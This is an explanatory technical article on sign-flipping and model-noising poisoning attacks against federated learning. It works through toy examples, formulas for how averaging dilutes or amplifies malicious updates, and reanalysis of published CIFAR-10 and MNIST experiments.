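# Sign-Flipping and Model-Noising Attacks on Federated Learning, and How Well Clustering Defenses Detect Them

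## What do clients send in federated learning, and how can a bad update reach the shared model?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, such as a million phone users or a dozen hospitals. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server. The server combines the results into a new shared model, and the process repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gboard keyboard (for predicting the next word), Apple's Siri and the bank WeBank among its users.

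Federated learning is vulnerable because the server uses whatever the clients send, and a client can send anything. Two of the simplest attacks are reversing the sign of every number in an honest result (sign-flipping) and adding random noise to it (model noising). Some defenses try to catch such clients by clustering, which groups similar results together.

### One training round

Here, a model is a long list of numbers called parameters. ResNet-18, an image classifier common in this research, has about eleven million. The global model, G, is the shared model at the start of the round. The round runs as follows.

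1. The server picks n clients and sends each of them G.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data, adjusting the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's errors.
3. Each client subtracts G from its trained model and sends the difference back. This difference is the client's update, uᵢ.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to G.

In symbols, the new global model is

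G' = G + (1/n) Σ uᵢ

This is federated averaging, or FedAvg. In McMahan and colleagues' version, the server averages the trained models themselves, which gives the same result because every client started from G. Their server also gives more weight to clients with more data. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, explain that security researchers prefer equal weights because a malicious client could claim to have an enormous dataset.

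Take a toy model with two parameters, G = (1.0, 2.0), and three clients.

| Client | Trained model | Update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.2, 1.9) | (0.2, −0.1) |
| 2 | (1.4, 1.7) | (0.4, −0.3) |
| 3 | (1.3, 1.8) | (0.3, −0.2) |

The updates add up to (0.9, −0.6). A third of that is (0.3, −0.2), so the new global model is (1.3, 1.8).

Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't generally produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each network on its own 600 images, and averaged them. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it made smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this effect by giving all clients the same starting parameters in every round, but a malicious client can send back parameters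 that are far from them.

### Why the server cannot check an update

To protect clients' privacy, federated learning keeps the training data and the training itself on their devices, so the server cannot recompute an update to check whether the client did the work. According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), an attacker who has taken over a phone controls its local data, the training procedure and its settings, and the finished parameters just before the phone sends them. The attacker can also change tactics from round to round, but does not control the server's combining rule or the training on honest clients.

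Nor does a strange update prove anything by itself. An honest client with strange data will send one too.

How much harm can a single client do? Under a plain average, as much as it likes. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this in two lines ("Byzantine" is the computer scientist's word for a participant that may behave in any way at all). Suppose client n wants the average update to equal some vector U of its own choosing. It sends

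uₙ = nU − (u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁)

The honest updates cancel, the sum is nU, and the average is U. The same attack works for any weighted sum that gives the malicious client a nonzero weight, so reweighting the clients does not help unless the server already knows which ones to ignore.

In the toy example, suppose client 3 is malicious and wants the average update to be (−10, 10). The other two updates add up to (0.6, −0.4), so client 3 sends (−30.6, 30.4). This cancels the updates from clients 1 and 2, and the global model moves to (−9, 12) instead of (1.3, 1.8). To hit the target exactly, client 3 must know the other updates, as Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker does. Without that knowledge, it can still get close by sending (−30, 30), which makes the average about (−9.8, 9.9).

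A malicious update damages the shared model mainly through its size. If no update, honest or malicious, is longer than L, then replacing an honest update with a malicious one moves the average of n updates by at most 2L/n, which is small when n is large.

Some evidence suggests that malicious clients do less damage in practice than the theorem implies. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) simulated attacks on federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round and the server taking a plain average of their updates. When 0.01% of clients were malicious and sent manipulated updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Training still converged, which they say directly contradicts the claim that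 one bad client is enough to prevent convergence.

The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem. The proof concerns a round in which the attacker takes part, which happens in only about one round in 200 when each round uses 50 clients and one client in 10,000 is malicious. A ten-point drop in accuracy is also large for an attack by one client in 10,000.

### Kinds of poisoning

Researchers call the deliberate corruption of training "poisoning", and they classify it by what the attacker tampers with and by what the attacker wants.

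In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data on a client, for instance by relabeling pictures of cats as dogs, and lets the training software run as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with training or rewrites the update directly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, finds model poisoning most prevalent in federated learning and in software supply chains. Sign-flipping and model noising are both model poisoning, because the attacker edits the update after training.

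Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, treat data poisoning as a subset of model poisoning because bad data leads to a bad update. That is fair, but some bad updates cannot come from any dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), which has a slope of either 0 or 1 in each of its inputs. No dataset will make training compute a slope of 7 there, but a model poisoner can enter 7 directly. This freedom helps explain why *XFED* (2026), which presents a model-poisoning attack, dismisses data poisoning as only minimally effective at lowering a global model's accuracy.

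Model poisoning gives an attacker more freedom than data poisoning, but it is harder to carry out because the attacker has to break into the device rather than just feed it bad examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a realistic attacker could reach up to 0.1% of clients by poisoning data, and up to 0.01% by poisoning models.

Sign-flipping and model noising are untargeted attacks, which try to make the global model worse overall. A backdoor attack instead makes the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger. In one example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels any car with a racing stripe as a bird.

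Researchers disagree about whether backdoors or untargeted attacks are more dangerous. Krauß and Dmitrienko choose backdoors because a backdoored model seems to work normally until someone gives it the trigger. Khan and colleagues consider backdoors much weaker because they affect only some inputs. The danger depends largely on whether anyone notices the attack. NIST expects untargeted poisoning to be visible in routine performance figures because it usually causes a large drop. But Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a smaller drop can go unnoticed, since an operator whose model scores 80% may never learn that it would have scored 85% without the attack.

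### The usual threat model

Papers on these attacks mostly make the same assumptions. The attacker controls f of the n clients in a round, where f is less than n/2. These clients know the current global model, can coordinate, and can send any update. The server is honest and sees each client's update separately.

The bound on f is needed because a server with no data of its own can only compare the updates with one another, so it must treat the most common behavior as honest. As Shome and Eiers (2026) observe in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, malicious clients determine what counts as honest if they form the majority. Honest clients must also be the majority among those the server picks in each round. A federation that is 60% honest overall can still draw a mostly malicious sample.

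Experimenters tend to set the share of malicious clients fairly close to the limit. Krauß and Dmitrienko use 20 clients with 9 malicious, the most their assumption permits, and Shome and Eiers use 25 with 9 malicious. Khan and colleagues describe 20% as a common benchmark. Such shares are unrealistic for Gboard. Shejwalkar and colleagues calculate that 25% of its roughly one billion installations would mean 250 million hijacked phones. Among a dozen hospitals, three malicious clients would reach the same share, although hospitals tend to have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. It seems best to treat the high shares as a stress test.

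The assumption that the server can inspect each update is at least as doubtful. An update can leak information about the data behind it, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result to the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that the server then cannot detect an unusual update or trace it to a client. Any defense that compares updates therefore requires either turning this protocol off or comparing the updates under encryption.

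### Data, accuracy and similarity

Honest updates are more alike when the clients' data are more alike. Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if every client's examples come from the same distribution, as when one large dataset is divided among clients at random. In the main experiment of Krauß and Dmitrienko, every client holds 2,560 images, 256 from each of ten classes. Otherwise the data are non-IID. For example, one client may hold mostly images of trucks while another has none. Data in real federations are usually non-IID, because a phone's data reflect its owner's habits. Non-IID data make honest updates point in more varied directions, so it is harder to tell an unusual client from a malicious one.

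Main-task accuracy measures the damage from an untargeted attack. It is the share of ordinary test inputs that the global model classifies correctly. The floor for comparison is chance level: with K equally common classes, guessing is right 1/K of the time, so 10% for ten classes and 50% for two. A naïve model is one that does no better than this. (If the classes are unequal, a model can beat 1/K without having learned anything, just by always naming the commonest class.)

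Detection accuracy is the share of clients that a defense correctly labels honest or malicious. A false positive is an honest client labeled malicious, and a false negative is a malicious client labeled honest. If 9 of 20 clients are malicious, a defense that catches all nine but wrongly flags one honest client scores 19/20, or 95%. A defense that labels every client honest still scores 11/20, or 55%, so a score in the fifties is not a good result in this setting.

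To compare updates, the server needs to measure their size and direction. The size is given by the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the toy example, client 2's update, (0.4, −0.3), has norm √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5, and client 1's, (0.2, −0.1), has norm √0.05 ≈ 0.22.

Cosine similarity gives the direction. Multiply the two updates entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by both norms:

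cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For clients 1 and 2 it is (0.08 + 0.03) / (0.22 × 0.5), or about 0.98, so their updates point in almost the same direction. The malicious update, (−30.6, 30.4), differs in both size and direction. Its norm is about 43, roughly 86 times that of client 2's update, and its cosine similarity to that update is −0.99.

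The result depends on which vectors go into the formula. Some methods compare updates with one another, while Krauß and Dmitrienko compare each client's whole trained model with the global model. Suppose client 2 reversed its update to (−0.4, 0.3). The norm would still be 0.5, but the cosine similarity to the honest update would be −1, the lowest possible value. The whole models would have nearly the same cosine similarity to G, 0.97 for the honest one and 0.98 for the reversed one, because G makes up most of both.

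## How does sign-flipping corrupt the combined model?

Two attacks are called "sign-flipping". In both, a malicious client trains honestly and then reverses the sign of the numbers it sends, but the attacks differ in which numbers the client reverses.

In update flipping, the client flips the sign of its update u, the change that training made to the global model G. It sends −c·u, where c is 1 for a plain flip and larger if the attacker also enlarges the update. In parameter flipping, the client flips the sign of its whole trained model and sends −(G + u). Update flipping works against the current round of training, while parameter flipping also cancels what the global model learned in earlier rounds.

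The toy model with three clients, which starts the round at G = (1.0, 2.0), shows the difference. Suppose client 2 is malicious.

| What client 2 does | What it sends | New global model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves honestly | Update (0.4, −0.3) | (1.3, 1.8) |
| Flips its update | Update (−0.4, 0.3) | (1.03, 2.0) |
| Flips its parameters | Model (−1.4, −1.7) | (0.37, 0.67) |

Update flipping leaves the global model almost where it was. Parameter flipping shrinks it to about a third of its former size.

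### Flipping the update

Suppose the honest clients have similar data, so that every honest update is close to the same vector u. Of the n clients, f are malicious, and each of those sends −c·u. The average update is then

((n − f) − c·f) / n × u

The fraction in front of u is the share of the round's honest progress that remains after the attack. When two of ten clients are malicious, this share depends on c as follows.

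| c | Share of honest progress left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.2 |

At 0.6, the global model still improves, but it needs about five rounds to make the progress it would otherwise make in three. At zero, training stops. Below zero, the global model moves in the direction that increases its errors, so the clients start the next round from a worse model.

The damage from reversal compounds over rounds. If an honest round closes half of the remaining distance to the best parameters, a round with a factor of 0.6 closes 30% of it. With a factor of −1.2, the distance grows by 60% per round, and after ten rounds it is about 110 times what it was. Real networks don't behave this neatly, but each bad round still makes the next starting point worse.

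If nine of 20 clients are malicious, a plain flip leaves (11 − 9)/20, or 0.1, of the honest progress. To reverse training, the attacker must scale its flipped updates by a factor c above 11/9, or about 1.22. With f malicious clients out of n, training stops when c = (n − f)/f, so an attacker with few clients must enlarge its updates a lot.

| Malicious share of the round | Progress left after a plain flip (c = 1) | c needed to stop training |
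|---|---|---|
| 2% (1 of 50) | 0.96 | 49 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |

A plain flip by one client in 50 therefore does little harm, reducing progress by 4% in the rounds where that client takes part.

In *RSA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 20 clients and c = 4. Their clients sent gradients rather than finished updates. A gradient gives the direction in which the model's errors grow fastest, and training steps the opposite way, so reversing a gradient reverses the step. Plain averaging failed with both four and eight malicious clients. For four, the formula gives (16 − 16)/20 = 0. For eight, it gives (12 − 32)/20 = −1, so the model should move backward as fast as it would normally move forward.

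*Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) similarly proves that, for a linear model, the expected damage is proportional to the malicious clients' share of the total weight and also depends on how much those clients change their updates. A plain flip changes an update by −2u, so a malicious share of f/n removes 2f/n of the progress, consistent with the formula. In the paper's simulations, accuracy fell further as the malicious share rose from zero to 50%, and flipping did more damage than random noise at the same share.

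The formula somewhat understates the damage because it treats honest updates as identical. In practice, each update combines a part common to all clients with a random part that depends on the client's data. Flipped updates cancel the common part, but flipping the random part doesn't change its size. If nine of 20 clients flip their updates without scaling them, the useful part of the average falls to a tenth while the random part stays about the same size, so training may suffer more than a tenfold slowdown would suggest. If the data are non-IID, the damage should also be uneven. For example, a malicious client that holds most of the truck pictures subtracts most of what the model would have learned about trucks.

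### Flipping the whole model

The effect of parameter flipping is easiest to see by averaging the trained models directly. If all clients have trained models close to G + u, then n − f of them send G + u and the other f send −(G + u). The new global model is

G' = ((n − 2f) / n) × (G + u)

When nine of 20 clients flip the signs of their parameters, the factor is 2/20, so every parameter in the global model shrinks to about a tenth of its value. If they flipped only their updates, the new global model would be G + 0.1u, so the attack would shrink that round's progress but not the existing model.

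If the server works with updates instead of whole models, the result is the same. The server expects the difference between the client's model and G, and here the difference is

−(G + u) − G = −(2G + u)

The malicious update is roughly twice the size of the whole model, because after a few rounds of training G is usually much larger than the change from any single round. In the toy example, the malicious update has a norm of 4.4, compared with 0.5 for client 2's honest update. The attacker doesn't need to choose a multiplier to make the update this large.

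### Does shrinking a network change its predictions?

Shrinking a network's weights to a tenth of their size would do no harm in the simplest kind of network. The explanation below is inferred from how networks compute, because the experiments on parameter flipping measure accuracy and do not isolate the cause.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the signal by its weights and then usually applies a simple function, most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Dividing ReLU's input by ten also divides its output by ten, so in a network made only of weights and ReLUs, dividing every weight by ten shrinks the signal by another factor of ten at each layer. After three layers, the score for each class is a thousandth of what it was. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and dividing all the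 scores by the same number does not change which is highest, so the model becomes less confident but its accuracy stays the same.

Most networks have other parts that do not shrink in step with the signal.

Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its signal, are the simplest case. Suppose a two-layer network gives an image scores of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", then adds biases of 0 and 0.5. The totals are 3 and 1.5, so it predicts "cat". Dividing every parameter by ten shrinks the scores a hundredfold, to 0.03 and 0.01, because the signal passes through two layers of weights. The biases shrink only tenfold, to 0 and 0.05. The totals are now 0.03 and 0.06, so the network predicts "dog". In a deeper network, the signal from the image shrinks even more relative to the last biases, until the network gives the same answer for every image.

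Residual branches cause a similar mismatch. Each block in a residual network such as ResNet-18 adds a correction F(x) to its input x, giving x + F(x). Smaller weights shrink F(x) but leave x unchanged. If the correction consists only of two layers of weights, scaling both layers to a tenth shrinks it to a hundredth, and the block returns its input almost unchanged.

Batch normalization is probably the most damaging of the three. A batch-normalization layer keeps its signal in a standard range by subtracting a stored mean and dividing by a stored standard deviation, both measured during training. Suppose the signal normally varies between 4 and 6, with a stored mean of 5 and a stored standard deviation of 1. The output then varies between −1 and 1. If the signal shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6 while the stored values stay the same, the output varies only between −4.6 and −4.4. A ReLU after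 this layer would usually turn all of these values into zero, erasing the differences between images.

The attacker could flip the stored values too, but they still would not match the signal, because networks usually store the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If averaging shrinks both the signal and the variance to a tenth, the standard deviation falls only to about a third.

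### One attacked round on CIFAR-10

Krauß and Dmitrienko measured the effect of parameter flipping on a working model. They took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and replaced its first and last layers. After 50 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 without any attack, it classified 62.99% of test images correctly. In the next round, all 20 clients trained the model for ten passes over their IID data. The nine malicious clients trained honestly, then multiplied every parameter by minus one. The server took a plain average of the clients' models.

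| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Global model before the round | 62.99% |
| Average of the 11 honest clients only | 63.57% |
| Average of the nine flipped models only | 10.00% |
| Average of all 20 clients | 10.00% |

One round of sign-flipping turned a working classifier into a naïve model. When the same number of malicious clients instead trained on randomly relabeled images, the model averaged without a defense still scored 57.03%.

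The global model had probably stopped responding to its input, since its accuracy was exactly 10.00%. The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, so a model that gives every image the same label scores exactly 10.00%. A model that guessed at random would usually miss that number by a few tenths of a percentage point. This fits the account of biases and batch normalization above, but it would also fit a numerical failure. If the attackers flipped the stored variances, their models would contain negative variances, which have no real square root. Re-measuring the batch-normalization statistics on clean images after the attack and testing the model again could separate these explanations. If mismatched statistics were the main cause, much of the accuracy should return.

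This result is not evidence about update flipping. A plain update flip by the same nine clients would have produced roughly G + 0.1u, which lies between models that score 62.99% and 63.57%. It would probably have scored about 63%, and nobody would have noticed an attack from that round alone.

The experiment also doesn't show what parameter flipping does when a smaller share of clients is malicious. With one malicious client in 20, the average keeps 90% of every parameter, and the network might well still work. The mismatches would be much milder, and the honest clients could repair some of the damage in the next round.

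### An accuracy below chance

In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) report an even worse collapse. They trained small image classifiers with ten clients on IID data for 50 rounds, and five of the clients flipped signs from round 15 onward. The figures below are for a plain average with no defense. Each is the mean accuracy over the rounds after the attack began, averaged over three runs.

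| Dataset | No attack | Sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.31% | 1.94% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 89.23% | 10.00% |
| MNIST | 98.43% | 9.77% |

These results do not fit the attack the paper describes. Kritharakis and colleagues define sign-flipping as inverting each element of the gradient vector, which is update flipping with c = 1. When half the clients do this, their updates cancel the honest progress and training should stall. The MNIST model would then stay about as accurate as it was in round 15. Random differences between the clients might make it drift and slowly get worse, but its accuracy drops sharply as soon as the attack starts.

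Parameter flipping would explain the sharp drop. In the paper's algorithm, clients send whole trained models for the server to average, so a client that reverses the sign of what it sends is flipping parameters. When half the clients are malicious, the factor (n − 2f)/n is zero, which leaves the global model's parameters near zero. Such a network tends to give every image the same label. That would score about 10% on Fashion-MNIST and close to 10% on MNIST, where the digits are not all equally common.

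The CIFAR-10 figure needs a different explanation, because 1.94% is far below chance. A model can score that low only if it still has information about the right answer and consistently outputs a different one. The figure is unlikely to be a misprint, since the three runs vary by only 0.71 points and two other combining rules in the same table also score about 2%.

A model trained backward could behave this way, because reversing the average update rewards wrong answers and may teach the model to rank the correct class last. But with half the clients malicious, the average reverses only if c is above 1, and no enlargement appears in the definition. The code that Kritharakis and colleagues published should show what the clients sent. Until someone checks it, the result is good evidence that the undefended average collapsed but does little to explain how. The CIFAR-10 model also did much worse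 than guessing, so "reduced to guessing" is the wrong description of it.

### Where the attack came from

Researchers tested reversed gradients before the attack was called "sign-flipping." In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues proved that one client can force a plain average to any value, and researchers then needed specific attacks for testing defenses. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), six of 20 clients replace their gradients with the negative sum of all the honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. *Phocas* (2018) repeats the test. The attackers need to know every honest gradient, and their multiplier is so large that the average becomes about −4 × 10²⁰ times the honest gradient. This is a good test of whether a defense can reject absurd values, but it reveals little about subtler attacks.

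A simpler attacker inverts only its own gradient. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) covers this case as one example of clients that multiply their own gradient by numbers chosen before they see it. This attacker needs no information about the other clients, and a hardware or software fault could produce the same behavior.

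The *RSA* paper followed a month later, and later work usually cites it for the attack. It may also be where the two versions of sign-flipping became confused. Li and colleagues define the attack as reversing and enlarging the client's message, which may be either a gradient or a whole local model. They needed this broad definition because clients send gradients in the standard methods they tested but send models in their own method. The definition therefore means update flipping in the standard methods and parameter flipping in theirs.

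Later papers flip either the model's weights or the client's update. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, flip the weights. They list gradient ascent, in which a client trains to increase its errors, as a separate attack. Gradient ascent is the same as update flipping for a single training step, but the two diverge over many steps because the ascending client recomputes its direction each time from a worse model. Xie, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *CoSIFL*, use update flipping: the client trains normally and multiplies the result by a negative constant.

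In a coordinated variant from *Fall of Empires* (2019), the attackers all send the same negative multiple of the honest average. The multiple can be small because the attack is meant to mislead robust combining rules, though a small multiple does little to a plain average.

| Paper | Year | What the attacker reverses | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* | 2018 | Sum of all honest gradients | −10²⁰ |
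| *Phocas* | 2018 | Sum of all honest gradients | −10²⁰ |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 2018 | Its own gradient | −1 |
| Li and colleagues (*RSA*) | 2018 | Its own gradient or whole model | −4 |
| *Fall of Empires* | 2019 | Average of the honest gradients | Negative, often small |
| Li and colleagues | 2019 | Its whole model | −1 |
| Li and colleagues | 2020 | Its own update | −1 |
| Krauß and Dmitrienko | 2023 | Its whole model | −1 |
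| Kritharakis and colleagues | 2025 | Its own update, as defined | −1 |
| Xie and colleagues | 2025 | Its own update | Any negative number |

Even a stated definition can be ambiguous. The same five researchers wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers on detecting malicious clients, but they describe the attack as flipping the model's weights in the first paper and its updates in the second. They may have changed the attack or only the wording. The 2020 paper also states that sign-flipping leaves the magnitude of the model's weights unchanged, which is true when a client flips its parameters but generally not when it flips its update.

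## How does model noising corrupt the combined model, and why does averaging often dilute it?

In model noising, a malicious client trains honestly and then adds a random number to every parameter before sending the result. It sends u + ε instead of its honest update u, where ε is usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), N(0, σ²I). Each parameter gets its own independent random number, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. About two-thirds of these numbers fall between −σ and σ.

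Noising has the same effect whether the client alters its update or its whole model, a choice that matters a great deal with sign-flipping. A client that adds noise ε to its whole model sends G + u + ε, where G is the global model and u is the client's honest update. Subtracting G leaves u + ε, the same as adding the noise to the update.

The attacker needs no information about the other clients and chooses only σ. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes Gaussian noise as the standard attack model in this field and notes that it allows exact formulas. Those formulas make it convenient for theorists but don't show that it is a strong attack.

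### Adding noise and sending only noise

Some attacks with similar names replace the honest result with random values instead of adding random values to it. The toy model from earlier, with G = (1.0, 2.0) and three clients, shows the difference. Suppose client 2 is malicious and its random numbers are (0.3, −0.6).

| What client 2 sends | Resulting update | New global model |
|---|---|---|
| Its honest update | (0.4, −0.3) | (1.3, 1.8) |
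| Its honest update plus noise | (0.7, −0.9) | (1.4, 1.6) |
| Noise in place of its update | (0.3, −0.6) | (1.27, 1.7) |
| Noise in place of its whole model | (−0.7, −2.6) | (0.93, 1.03) |

A client that adds noise still contributes its honest training. If f of the n clients send only noise as their updates, the average keeps (n − f)/n of the round's honest progress. If they send noise in place of their whole models, the existing global model shrinks to the same fraction of its size, much as it does under parameter flipping. With nine malicious clients out of 20, 55% of the global model remains.

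The name "Gaussian attack" can refer to either kind. In *FedSharp* (2026), it means replacing the whole model with a random vector. Added noise alone could hardly count as an attack there, because clients exchange models over noisy links and even honest models arrive with Gaussian noise.

*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) describes two more ways to generate a fake result. The attacker can choose each value at random from an interval [−R, R], which it infers from the global model, or sample from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the other clients' updates. According to the survey, the first method is more harmful and easier to detect. This is plausible because the Gaussian samples center on the honest average, so they tend to move the model in the right direction. The survey also mentions free riders, who send random updates to collect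 a reward for training they never did.

### How much noise survives averaging

The server divides every client's contribution by n, so each malicious client's noise reaches the global model with a standard deviation of σ/n. Independent noises partly cancel, because one client's number for a given parameter may be positive while another's is negative. Their variances (squared standard deviations) add up, which gives a total variance of fσ²/n². The noise left in each parameter of the global model therefore has a standard deviation of

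σ√f / n

Malicious clients can prevent the cancellation by all sending the same noise, for instance by agreeing on a seed for their random-number generators. The noises then add up in full, leaving

σf / n

If nine of 20 clients are malicious and each adds noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the averaged model has a standard deviation of 0.15σ when they draw it independently and 0.45σ when they all add the same noise. Sharing the noise therefore makes it three times as strong, and the gap widens in larger federations with the same proportion of malicious clients.

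| Clients in the round | Malicious clients | Noise left if independent | Noise left if shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 0.15σ | 0.45σ |
| 100 | 45 | 0.067σ | 0.45σ |
| 1,000 | 450 | 0.021σ | 0.45σ |
| 50 | 1 | 0.02σ | 0.02σ |

Independent noising therefore gets weaker as a federation grows, even if the malicious share stays the same, whereas sign-flipping does not, because its effect depends only on that share and the multiplier. Noising gets weaker still if the attackers act only some of the time. In *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, each malicious client adds noise with a fixed probability p at each step. Under a plain average, the typical leftover noise would then be σ√(pf)/n, so clients that attacked a quarter of the time would leave half as much noise as clients that attacked at every step.

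None of this caps the damage, because a noising client can always choose a larger σ. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues expect a small minority's attack to dissipate in the average, but they describe attackers who compensate in a similar way, by multiplying their updates.

### Noise that looks tiny can be long

A small σ can still produce a large vector. The squared length of ε is the sum of d squared random numbers, where d is the number of parameters. Each square averages σ², so the squared length is about dσ² and the length is about

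σ√d

ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, so √d is about 3,317. With σ = 0.001, one client's noise has a length of about 3.3. After averaging over 20 clients, nine of them malicious, the noise has a length of about 0.5 if the nine add independent noise, or 1.5 if they all add the same noise.

Suppose an honest update has a length of 1. The noise that a single malicious client adds is then more than three times as long as the honest update it hides. Averaging shrinks the noise to 0.5, while the honest part keeps its length of 1, assuming that the clients' honest updates are nearly identical. The two parts are almost exactly perpendicular, as a random vector in millions of dimensions is to any given direction. The average update therefore has a length of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, and its cosine similarity to the honest direction is about 0.89, so the global model still moves mostly the right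 way.

Nine clients that flipped their updates without enlarging them would damage the round much more. Each would send a vector of length 1 instead of 3.5, but together they would cancel 0.9 of the honest progress because their vectors all point backward, while the noise vectors point in nine unrelated directions. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2025) similarly describes inverted signs as misguiding training systematically and Gaussian noise as making the updates more variable.

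In Li and colleagues' 2020 formula for linear models, every term contains the average of what the attackers add, so noise that averages zero causes no shift on average. Such noise still lowered accuracy in their simulations, because the parameters can be wrong every time even if their errors average to zero.

A standard approximation shows how the damage grows. Training lowers a score called the loss, which measures the model's errors. If small, independent noise with standard deviation s reaches every parameter, the loss rises on average by about

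½ s² × (the sum of the loss's curvatures)

The curvature for a parameter measures how sharply the loss bends as that parameter changes. The expected damage has no term linear in s, because a small step in a random direction is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Since the damage grows with s², averaging reduces it by a larger factor than it reduces the standard deviation. Nine malicious clients out of 20 leave noise of 0.15σ in the global model, so the expected damage is about 0.15², or 2%, of what noise of σ does to a single client's model.

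### One noised round on CIFAR-10

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested noising in the same attacked round they used for sign-flipping, with nine malicious clients out of 20 and no defense.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honest clients' own models (average accuracy) | 57.58% |
| Noised clients' own models (average accuracy) | 46.65% |
| Average of the nine noised models only | 62.73% |
| Average of all 20 clients | 63.07% |
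| Average of the 11 honest clients only | 63.57% |

The noise lowered the score of each malicious client's model by about 11 points, but it had little effect once the server averaged the models. When averaged, the nine noised models scored 16 points higher than they did individually, because the noise partly canceled. Averaging also raised the honest models' score by about six points, because the random variation in each client's training partly cancels too.

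The square rule roughly predicts these results. Averaging nine noised models cuts the standard deviation to a third and the damage to a ninth, so an 11-point drop in accuracy should shrink to about 1.2 points. The average of the nine models fell 0.84 points short of the honest average. For all 20 clients, the rule predicts a drop of about a quarter of a point, and the actual drop was half a point. The agreement is decent, given that the rule concerns loss rather than accuracy and that half a point is only 50 of the 10,000 test images.

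The attack did little damage compared with parameter flipping, which left the same model at 10%. The global model started at 62.99%, and an honest round would have raised it by 0.58 points. With the noised clients included, it rose by only 0.08. If that half-point difference is not due to chance, the noise still removed most of the round's gain.

Krauß and Dmitrienko give no σ for the attack, but another of their experiments allows an estimate. They tested a defense that limits the length of each update and then adds noise to the combined model at a level of 0.01, and they also tested it without the noise. Across the eight attacks other than sign-flipping, the added noise lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points. The attackers' noise lowered their own models' accuracy by 11 points, so its σ was probably also around 0.01. The estimate is rough because the two kinds of noise went into different models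 and a "noise level" can be a multiplier instead of a standard deviation.

### Experiments in which random values did serious damage

Two other papers report far larger losses from random values under a plain average.

| Paper | Dataset | No attack | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kritharakis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 67.31% | 12.21% |
| Kritharakis and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 89.23% | 32.76% |
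| Kritharakis and colleagues | MNIST | 98.43% | 11.68% |
| Fereidooni and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 31.2% |
| Fereidooni and colleagues | MNIST | 98.7% | 55.4% |
| Fereidooni and colleagues | EMNIST (letters and digits) | 81.4% | 23.1% |

The share of malicious clients does not explain the disagreement, because it was 45% for Krauß and Dmitrienko, 50% for Kritharakis and colleagues, and 49% for *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023).

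In the experiments of Kritharakis and colleagues, the size of the noise is enough to explain the collapse. Five of ten clients added noise with a standard deviation of 1, so averaging leaves noise with a standard deviation of √5/10, or about 0.22, in every parameter of the global model. For comparison, PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, starts the weights of a layer with 400 inputs between −0.05 and 0.05 by default. Noise of 0.22 would overwhelm weights of that size. It is also about 150 times the noise left after averaging in the experiment of Krauß and Dmitrienko, if their σ was near 0.01.

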